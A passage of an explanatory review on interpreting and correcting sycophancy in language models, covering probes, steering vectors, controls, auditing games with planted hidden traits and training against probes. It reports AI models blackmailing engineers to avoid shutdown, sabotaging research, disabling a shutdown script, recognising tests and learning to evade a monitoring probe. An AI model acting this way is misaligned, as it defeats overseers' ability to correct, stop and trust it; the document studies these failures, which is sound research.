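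The smallest of ARC's three worked examples has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. From its weights, the researchers calculated that it should err about once in 13,000 inputs, very close to the measured rate. They consider an explanation complete when it is no more surprising than the training that produced the network, so they measured the "surprise" in theirs in bits. They counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons between certain coefficients, and about 22 for the near equality of others. The total of about 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied to the weights.

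The researchers tried to explain a network with 432 parameters that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do, including one that keeps track of the largest number before the latest one, and used the same idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones or account for the errors in their approximations. They couldn't derive the network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling could measure it, so by their own standard the explanation was incomplete. Most published accounts of sycophancy circuits concern much larger networks and explain a much smaller part of them.

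Later in 2026, ARC launched a contest for better methods, again on random networks. It acknowledged that its own methods break down as networks get deeper and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with about 17 million weights. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gave the entry deadline as 17 October 2026.

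Success on larger trained networks might still not satisfy someone who wants to know why a model flatters people. ARC expects that the explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so that only an algorithm could use it. Gross and colleagues' proofs start from an account that people can understand, but lose accuracy wherever that account is imperfect.

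Deriving a trait score adds two difficulties. The judge is often a language model, so it would have to be analysed as well as the model it scores. The prompts also come from people, and their distribution, *D*, has no formula. A researcher at ARC, writing in a personal capacity in 2026, accepts that only measurement can show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. He argues that sampling is safe for this purpose because nothing has shaped users to look good to testers, as training may have done to the model. He proposes estimating *D* from samples of real prompts and deriving the model's behaviour on *D* from its weights. He says ARC has so far spent very little time on the details.

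## How can a wrong explanation pass its tests, and what would catch it?

No one can yet derive a large model's sycophancy from its weights, so the evidence for a proposed mechanism usually comes from weaker tests, and a wrong explanation can pass all of them. These tests check whether a probe detects the trait, a steering vector changes it, or an ablation reduces it.

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis picked out parts of the fish's brain whose activity seemed to match the emotions in the photographs. It had tested so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and it did not correct for this.

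*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for interpreting AI can return plausible findings where there is nothing to find. Its basic check is to run the whole analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism in question. In the paper, this network is BERT with its trained weights replaced by random ones. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

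Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. In a larger test on 1,000 sentences, the paper compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 random copies. Probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies at any layer. The words of a review carry much of its sentiment, and random layers pass some of that information on. A sycophancy probe could succeed in the same way, because the words "I think the answer is (B)" are in the prompt whatever the model does with them.

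### What the explanation has to predict

The paper proposes that researchers define an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution of causal queries, μ, a class of admissible explanations, and an error measure, *D*. A causal query is any well-defined question about the network, including what would happen if someone changed one of its activations. The score of an explanation *e* is its average error over the queries:

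$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(\text{true answer to } q,\; \text{answer that } e \text{ gives to } q\big)\right]$$

One example is the claim that a direction explains a model's sycophancy. The class of explanations might be all single directions at one layer, each with a rule that converts a position along the direction into a predicted rate of caving. The queries might be how often the model caves on the test prompts, after the researcher ablates the direction, and on a new topic. The error could be the gap between the predicted and measured rates.

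Suppose the explanation predicts rates of 60%, 10% and 60% for three queries, and the measured rates are 60%, 10% and 20%. If μ includes only the first two queries, the average error is zero. If it weights all three equally, the average error is about 13 percentage points. A claim that the explanation "fits" therefore means little until the researcher says which queries it was tested on.

If even the best explanation in the class has a large error, the class is too simple, and perhaps no single direction accounts for the trait. If several incompatible explanations tie for the lowest error, the task is non-identifiable, and the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. More data of the same kind won't break the tie, and neither will dropping queries, since an explanation that answers every query correctly also answers any subset of them correctly.

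### Two directions that fit every test prompt

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. $h_1$ is 2 when the user names a wrong answer, $h_2$ is 2 when the user sounds sure, and each is 0 otherwise. The model abandons its correct answer when $q = h_1 + h_2 - 3$ is above zero. In the researcher's test set, every user either names a wrong answer and sounds sure, or does neither.

| Prompt | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | *q* | Result |
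|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set: names an answer, sounds sure | 2 | 2 | 1 | caves |
| Test set: neither | 0 | 0 | −3 | holds firm |
| New: names an answer hesitantly | 2 | 0 | −1 | holds firm |
| New: sounds sure, names no answer | 0 | 2 | −1 | holds firm |

One researcher proposes the direction (1, 0) and concludes that the model defers to named answers. Another proposes (0, 1) and concludes that it defers to confidence. Either number separates the test prompts perfectly. Adding 4 to either one makes the model cave on the neutral prompts. Setting either one to zero stops all the caving, so both directions have 100% coverage.

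The new prompts show that both explanations are wrong, because the model caves only when the user is confident and also names an answer. The first researcher expects the model to cave to a hesitant user who names an answer, and the second expects it to cave to a confident user who names none, but it caves to neither user. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar case in machine translation, where a model might use a person's profession as a proxy for gender or respond to gender directly. Both readings are reproducible, so only testing their different predictions outside the original data can show which one justifies an intervention.

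Different circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, components A and B both copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. A circuit of A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does a circuit of B alone. The two are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right. Switching off A in the full network reveals the error in the A-only circuit, which predicts that the output will go off, when in fact B keeps it on. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention.

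Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit equally well in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced its answers perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they could assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons in about 536 consistent ways, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a very simple behaviour. They also ran a stricter test, which changes internal states and checks that the output responds as a proposed algorithm predicts. The two different algorithms they tried both passed perfectly, so this test did not single out one explanation either.

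The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several tasks at once lowered the number, at least up to four tasks. It is hard to say what this implies for language models, which are vastly larger but also perform far more tasks with the same components. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

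### Do equivalent steering vectors exist in real models?

For steering vectors, the argument starts from the layers after the one that a researcher steers. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to the activation, adding α*v* changes the logits by approximately α*Jv*. Suppose some other direction $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

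and the two vectors steer identically even though they point in different directions. *J* varies between prompts, however, so a direction that does nothing on one prompt may matter on another. A wide range of test prompts should therefore leave fewer equivalent vectors than a narrow one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested whether different steering vectors produce similar trait scores. They studied five traits, including agreeableness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random perpendicular directions to each steering vector and compared the trait scores on 100 new prompts. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Vectors from two different extraction methods also produced similar scores, although their cosine similarities ranged from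 −0.54 to 0.32.

Their measurements support a weaker claim than their conclusion that infinitely many directions are behaviourally equivalent. The random directions in the main test had a length of 1, which may be tiny compared with the steering vector. In a separate test, they used random directions as long as the steering vector, and the logits changed a great deal. For agreeableness in Llama, steering moved the logits by a distance of 120, and adding the random direction moved them by another 85. Qwen's figures were 76 and 65.

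Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the logits more than adding a random direction did. In Qwen, adding had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of replacing. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that perpendicular vector, so one would expect a ratio of about 0.71 if the model were equally sensitive to all directions, with no inert ones. Llama's ratios were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, and are somewhat better evidence of inert directions.

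Similar trait scores can also mean that neither vector changes the trait much. In another of their experiments, the scores for agreeableness and truthfulness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations on familiar kinds of prompt, which they attribute to noisy classifiers. The study does show that a coarse judge can give nearly the same score to models whose outputs differ substantially. This agrees with the earlier finding that vectors from seven prompt formats steered about equally well while pointing in quite different directions, so successful steering is not enough to identify a unique sycophancy direction.

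### Controls for a claim about a trait

Several inexpensive controls exclude particular ways of being wrong.

| Control | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance of that strength would change the trait |
| Randomised models | The probe reads the words of the prompt, not something the model learned |
| Shuffled labels | The method finds a direction between any two groups of examples |
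| A second judge | The vector changes something that one judge happens to reward |
| Prompts written by others | The result depends on the researcher's own wording |

Comparing the real direction with random ones matters because disturbing a model can reduce sycophancy by itself. In the earlier experiment, steering attention heads in random directions lowered Llama's caving rate by nine points. The comparison is fair only if the random vectors are as long as the real one. Even then, the model's activations may hardly vary along many random directions. A more demanding comparison is to shuffle the labels "sycophantic" and "not sycophantic", recompute the difference in means and scale the result to the same length.

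*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple way to turn such comparisons into a significance test. If *B* is the number of random controls, then

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with an effect at least as large}}{B + 1}$$

If the real vector reduces caving more than all 20 random directions, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If one random direction does as well, *p* is 2/21, or nearly 0.10. The random directions also have to go through the same selection as the real vector, so a researcher who picks the best layer for the real vector should pick the best layer for each random one too. Without this step, trying 32 layers and reporting the best one gives about an 81% chance of finding at least one result below 0.05 when there is no effect, assuming the layers are independent.

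This control suits probes better than steering, because a randomised model writes gibberish and so can't be sycophantic in any meaningful sense. The control also doesn't show that information is absent. The paper trained probes to predict the coordinates of places from a small language model's activations. The model's representations of the place names, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The important measure is how much the trained layers add to that. For a sycophancy probe, a researcher could keep the trained word representations, randomise the layers and see how much accuracy remains.

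A second judge helps when the first may be scoring length or warmth instead of the trait. Two language models may share that bias, so having people score a sample also helps. Prompts written by someone else are a stronger check than the usual random held-out part of one's own dataset. If every user in the dataset objects with "I don't think that's right", the held-out part will contain the same phrase.

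All of these controls could still miss the error in the two-direction example. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would beat random directions, satisfy any judge and still work with new wording, as long as the new users also either named an answer and sounded confident, or did neither. To catch the error, someone has to work out where the explanation could fail and test it there.

### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

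*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses known mechanisms to predict when Llama-3-8B-Instruct will answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to identify the mechanisms. In one task, the model must judge whether an item's price lies between two bounds, which requires computing intermediate facts, such as whether the price is above the lower bound.

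Their best method, counterfactual simulation, first finds the part of the activation that carries such a fact on ordinary prompts. It then copies that part from a new prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers change as the mechanism predicts, the model has probably computed the fact on the new prompt too, so the method predicts a correct answer. They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe trained on the prompt's last token to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing.

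| Change to the task | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Probe on last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: different currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Who receives something: names from another language | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU): distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| Following an instruction: reworded prompt | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.648 |

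The probe scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions, higher than counterfactual simulation at 0.907, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of ten such changes. Anyone who tested only on the original distribution would therefore have preferred the feature that generalised worse.

The method's advantage was small on MMLU, and on unaltered MMLU questions it did slightly worse than the model's confidence (0.785 against 0.810). Huang and colleagues suggest that MMLU's subjects share little except the multiple-choice format, so researchers know only a small part of the mechanism. Many studies of sycophantic agreement also use MMLU questions. Huang and colleagues also found that some features in earlier layers strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, because the model computes them whether or not its final answer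 is right. The heads that carry a user's opinion may well predict sycophancy poorly for the same reason, if they are as active when the model keeps its answer as when it gives in to the user.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made predictions about whole models instead of single answers. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a model could classify the strings correctly by learning either rule. The string "())(" separates the rules because it has two of each bracket but is not properly nested.

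All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and others judged a string by its first bracket, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. Accuracy on familiar strings therefore could not show which of the three dispositions a model had.

The researchers looked at attention only on familiar strings. Some heads distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, and models with at least one such head usually turned out to follow the nesting rule. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other models would turn English statements into questions.

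Heads that predicted that a model would apply the nesting rule did not always cause it to do so. Forcing attention to be uniform made models with one type of head worse at applying the rule to unfamiliar strings, but it made models with the other type better, so their attention pattern had been hindering them. The effects of ablation on familiar strings were also a poor guide to its effects on unfamiliar ones. Uniform attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the correlation between its effects on the two sets was just 0.24. If ablating a component changes nothing on one set of prompts, that is weak evidence that the component doesn't matter on others.

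The two studies differ on whether a good predictor has to be a cause, but they predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers one model would get right, which requires a feature the model is using. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model had learned, and a by-product of learning can reveal the rule without helping the model apply it. Li and colleagues' approach also needed hundreds of models, which nobody has for a large chatbot. Successful prediction can support a claim about when a model will cave, but showing which components make it cave still requires interventions. A demanding test for the opinion heads would be to use their activity to predict caving in long conversations, and to publish the predictions before measuring it.

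### Models with planted traits

No one knows the true explanation of ordinary sycophancy, so a proposed explanation can't be checked against it. Researchers who train a trait into a model at least know what they trained. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 auditing game in which four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this. This is the model discussed earlier that favors extra verses and chocolate. Three of the teams found the hidden objective.

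People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead used an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could be run repeatedly. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and deferring to users who are wrong. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They also trained all the models not to confess. The investigator could question a model, use one extra tool and then make a generous ten guesses.

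With conversation alone, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or change activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the milder of two kinds of training against confession, but lowered it by three to four points for models given the stronger kind. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

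The investigator reliably found flattery just by talking to the models, but it identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs. With access to transcripts from Petri, a tool that conducts longer conversations automatically, it succeeded in 41. It also tended to mistake a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation for sycophancy, even though the transcripts showed the pattern clearly. Controls are meant to prevent this kind of mistake. A more capable investigator might well use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between what the tools show and what the investigator concludes to narrow.

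Newer audits have targeted more serious behaviour. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. The blind test used three such models, which committed sabotage during internal use, for example by deleting data, but generally behaved normally elsewhere. Anthropic had not trained them to hide their sabotage or evade the audit, so they were easier to catch than a model that conceals its aims.

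Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders in May and used them in auditing Claude Opus 4.6. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is accurate, the description carries information about the original, but it could still be misleading. One way to check whether the descriptions are true is to test them on models with deliberately planted traits.

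These games mostly test whether an investigator can discover a trait. They don't test whether an explanation of its mechanism is right, because the trainers know what behaviour they planted but not which components produce it.

### Does success on planted traits carry over?

Planted traits may be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned only on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations on the first five tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on baking and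 asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking a cake.

An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good as investigators that could only chat with the models at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so a model can lower its error by favouring that subject on every input. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which is consistent with overfitting.

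Ordinary sycophancy probably leaves no such trace, because it develops over training on a huge variety of subjects rather than from a constant lean towards one topic. Methods that read activations may therefore look better on planted traits than they would on natural ones. The *AuditBench* results suggest the same, since those methods helped mainly on models trained on documents about a single behaviour. The best conversational tool also did better on these models, succeeding in over 80% of runs, perhaps because continuing plain text resembles their training. The objection is also relevant to research into persona features, much of which compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning. Six of the 33 models were examples of emergent misalignment.

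Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well, and Minder and colleagues can't rule out other artefacts. Sheshadri and colleagues had mixed in general conversations when training models from examples. Those models were harder to audit, but the researchers still describe all their models as narrow fine-tunes.

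A method that can't find a trait deliberately trained into a model is unlikely to explain one that arose by accident, but finding a planted trait is weaker evidence that the method works on natural ones. To test explanations of natural traits, researchers could use the published checkpoints of open models, in which the habit of dropping a correct answer under pressure appears only after post-training. An explanation found in the finished model should predict, from activations alone, the checkpoint at which the habit begins.

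## Can trait-level findings guide monitoring and training?

A developer may want to use a finding about sycophancy long before anyone can fully explain the trait. How good the finding has to be depends on what the developer uses it for.

| Use | What the finding must get right | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trait during deployment | Which conversations show the trait | Error rates on real conversations, including long and unusual ones |
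| Penalising the trait in training | What the model will do instead | A separate measure of the behaviour after training |
| Predicting what training will do to the trait | Which behaviours share a cause | Predictions, made in advance, about behaviours that the training data leave out |

Monitoring needs only a correlation that holds in real conversations. Training changes the model, so it can break a correlation that was reliable before.

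### Reading a trait during deployment

Suppose a probe flags 80% of sycophantic conversations and 10% of the rest. Of the personal-guidance conversations described earlier, 9% were sycophantic overall, as were 38% of those about spirituality. At the overall rate, the probe would flag 72 sycophantic conversations in every thousand and 91 others, so 44% of its flags would be right. Among the spirituality conversations, 83% would be right. For a tendency that appears in one conversation in a thousand, such as encouraging a delusion, fewer than 1% of flags would be right. A test set that is half sycophantic would hide these differences.

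Sycophancy usually shows in the text, so a judge that reads the replies is the obvious alternative to a probe. A probe takes less compute because the model has already computed the activations, and it might also reveal that the model represented a claim as false while agreeing with it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a more general reason to examine a model's internals. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more.

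Knowing what a probe's inputs mean doesn't guarantee that it will work on new data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder features would generalise better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not, as the team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

Even a crude steering vector can help correct a misleading measurement, though. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, its rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a steering vector for this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The same problem could affect any trait score whose prompts look like a test. Google DeepMind warns that researchers must still show that the change comes from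 suppressing test recognition and not from a side effect of steering.

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words and do not require choosing a trait in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that the descriptions include facts about the user that the model could infer, such as occupation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, argues that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that the describing model may itself produce the thought it is supposed to detect. For monitoring, the descriptions are therefore more useful for suggesting what to investigate than for triggering alarms.

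### What a model assumes about its user

A model might reassure people because it represents them as wanting reassurance. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*. They first asked models to describe the user behind a prompt. On requests for personal advice and posts about conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". They then had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was in the right.

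Next, they trained linear probes on two Llama models to predict these scores from the average activation over the prompt. With scores from Llama-3.3-70B as labels, the probes separated high from low scores with an AUROC of 0.85 in that model and 0.81 in Llama-3.1-8B. Because the probes could also predict labels based on another model's assessment of the user, they may be detecting cues about what the user seems to want rather than an assumption that affects the model's behavior.

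Cheng and colleagues obtained some causal evidence from steering, scoring the replies with graded versions of the ELEPHANT measures. Strengthening the directions for emotional support or validation-seeking increased emotional validation, and weakening them reduced it. Strengthening the directions for wanting information or practical help reduced validation and slightly reduced acceptance of a user's flawed framing. Contrary to their expectations, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made replies more evasive. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity gives more opinionated, and so more direct, answers.

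Within the range Cheng and colleagues used, the steering lowered general quality, as scored by a separate reward model, by at most about 10%. Vectors from probes trained directly on sycophancy ratings changed sycophancy by a similar amount but lowered that score by more than 50% in the worst case. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions mediate sycophancy. The smaller drop in quality is useful in practice even if they are wrong, which is possible because steering along a direction can be less disruptive without that direction being the cause of sycophancy.

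Cheng and colleagues also appended instructions to assume, or not to assume, that the user wanted something. All but two of the 63 probes responded as expected. A probe that only detected words such as "emotional support" would respond too, and they acknowledge that their directions may capture correlated features of language. A stricter test would add the instruction while holding the activation's position along the direction fixed. If the model then became no more reassuring, this would show that the instruction changes the model's behavior through that direction.

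The method had weaker and noisier effects on factual sycophancy. This fits the earlier evidence that reassurance and agreement with false claims have partly separate mechanisms. A monitor that tracks a model's assumptions about users would therefore miss many cases where the model gives in to a false claim.

Cheng and colleagues propose that models make these assumptions because they learn from conversations between people, who want different things from each other than they want from AI. On statements written to seek validation indirectly, crowdworkers chose reassurance or empathy as the main aim 94% of the time when they imagined a human audience and 58% when they imagined asking an AI system. For Reddit posts about wrongdoing, the figures were 68% and 54%. One group was asked what the asker was seeking and the other what they themselves would expect, which could explain part of the gap.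 More than half still expected reassurance or empathy from an AI, so the assumption is often right. A reply is sycophantic when it gives reassurance that the facts don't support, and a probe on the user's wishes can't detect that on its own.

### Penalising a probe in training

Developers could also use a probe to change the model permanently. If *R*(*y*) is the reward for a reply and *p*(*y*) is a probe's sycophancy score, training can use

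$$R'(y) = R(y) - \lambda\, p(y)$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman tried this early on, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They placed the probe in the reward model, which tends to learn from human ratings that agreement is good, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. Optimising the adjusted reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. They presented the method as a general one for behaviours that training on human feedback doesn't discourage enough.

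Training could stop the probe from detecting the trait without removing the trait. Suppose a model can represent deference in either of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and caves if either one is 2. Raters give 1 point for caving. The probe reads only $h_1$, and the penalty equals $h_1$.

| $h_1, h_2$ | Behaviour | Reward from raters | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | caves | 1 | 2 | −1 |
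| 0, 0 | holds firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | caves | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training favours the last state, in which the model caves as much as before and the probe detects nothing. The penalty leaves the original reward for caving in place, so the model gets the most reward by caving in ways the probe misses. Putting the probe in a fixed reward model helps a little, because training the chat model can't change the reward model's activations for a given response. But the chat model can still learn wordings that the reward model scores highly and the probe doesn't detect, such as flattery subtler than any in the probe's training data.

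A commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) regards this as the main limit on partial methods, and thinks it safer to use the signal to improve a training method than to train against the signal directly. Training against the signal applies far more optimization pressure. Choosing the best of ten finished models by their probe scores applies at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of selection, while gradient descent can adjust every weight to lower the score at every step.

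To tell whether penalising a probe's score in training worked, a developer needs a second probe built from different examples and a behavioural audit with new prompts, neither of them used in training. If the penalised probe's score falls sharply but the audit results barely change, the model has probably learned to evade the probe. Agreement between the two probes isn't enough, because two linear probes for the same trait may miss the same behaviour.

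Later researchers have used directions in training without adding a penalty. Kowal and colleagues used a trait's direction to choose which training examples to remove. This doesn't reward evasion, because the direction isn't used once training starts. Google DeepMind's team cites another method, which ablates a concept's direction during fine-tuning to influence what the model learns. If the data still reward the trait, the model might learn it along another direction, so this method needs the same independent audit.

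### Training on answers and training on reasons

A behavioural score can fail in the same way as a probe. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a more serious tendency than sycophancy. In fictional tests, some Claude models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each took the harmful option.

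| Training data | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that discuss ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so these conversations look quite unlike the test. Training on the advice data nevertheless matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and did better on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios lowered the test score but did not reduce misalignment on the held-out audit measures. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the problem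 nearly solved, even though the test could no longer reliably detect it.

The researchers had Claude rewrite each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the harmful rate was 19% even though the replies covered the same dilemmas, so the subject of the advice was not enough by itself.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. With a large enough mixture, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The remaining rate is still high, and the researchers caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they don't fully understand why the methods work.

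### Does transfer show a common cause?

These results bear on whether a trait has one internal cause, because changing a shared cause should change every behaviour that depends on it. Suppose the log-odds of misbehaving in situation *k* are the sum of a shared term and a local one:

$$\text{log-odds}_k = c + l_k$$

If a developer trains on *n* equally important situations, every example updates *c*, but only one in *n* updates any particular $l_k$. With ordinary gradient descent, *c* moves *n* times as far as each local term. If training on one situation lowers its log-odds by 4, *c* and the local term each fall by 2, so the log-odds in an untrained situation also fall by 2. If training on nine situations lowers the log-odds in each by 4, *c* falls by 3.6, and so do the log-odds in an untrained situation. Varied training data should therefore transfer better, as Kutasov and colleagues found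 when they added unused tools and more varied instructions to otherwise ordinary safety training.

Training may transfer poorly because the behaviour has no shared cause across inputs, or because the model found an easier local solution, such as recognising scenarios that resemble the test and behaving well in those. In the second case, the shared cause is intact and something new cancels it. Behavioural scores can't distinguish these cases, but a researcher could look for components that training added, ablate them, and see whether the old behaviour returns.

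Good transfer also has more than one possible explanation. Advice and action may both depend on a representation of what is wrong, or of what the Assistant is like. The second possibility fits the research on persona features, as well as Kutasov and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a variant of one test where the AI in the story had a different name. But training on a large set of documents could instead improve many separate mechanisms at once. To show that one internal variable is responsible, researchers would need to measure it before and after training, then check that its change predicts the improvement on tests they had not used.

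For sycophancy, the evidence on transfer is more encouraging than the blackmail result might suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, treating each separately. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted and also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on larger models. The agents optimised for several benchmarks per failure, which may have made narrow solutions harder to find.

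Training on good traits doesn't transfer equally well in every model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour in other areas. The effect appeared in the open model GPT-OSS-20B but was much weaker in others. They suspect that their data were too poor to teach the newer models much, and that those models had less room to improve. Both explanations could be true even if all the models organise traits the same way internally.

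Anthropic's later assessment is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings can both be true, because the May experiments show that some data transfer much better than others. Those experiments also mostly used older, smaller models on a few tests. A developer can't yet assume that training a trait in one setting will change it in others.

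### Useful results or full understanding?

Researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. Google DeepMind's team announced in 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems it considers important for making advanced AI safe. It measures progress with proxy tasks, such as finding a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model, because researchers can easily fool themselves without an external test. Anthropic's team also once aimed mainly to understand networks fully, but Lindsey explains that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that models don't verbalise and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems have made these investigations more urgent.

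Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured how accurately they rebuilt activations, but found it hard to tell what a given error meant in practice. Some questions could be answered without examining activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and noticed that the task conflicted with the shutdown instruction. Once the prompt said that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. A similar test for sycophancy would tell the model that the user wants corrections and measure how much less often it caves.

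Gao argues for fuller understanding. He compares it to using a proper debugger, and partial methods to printing a few of a program's values at a time, which can leave a programmer with several wrong assumptions. His stronger argument is that someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, and that future models will probably differ a great deal from current ones. The blackmail training illustrates the problem, because its success on the test didn't indicate that it would fail elsewhere.

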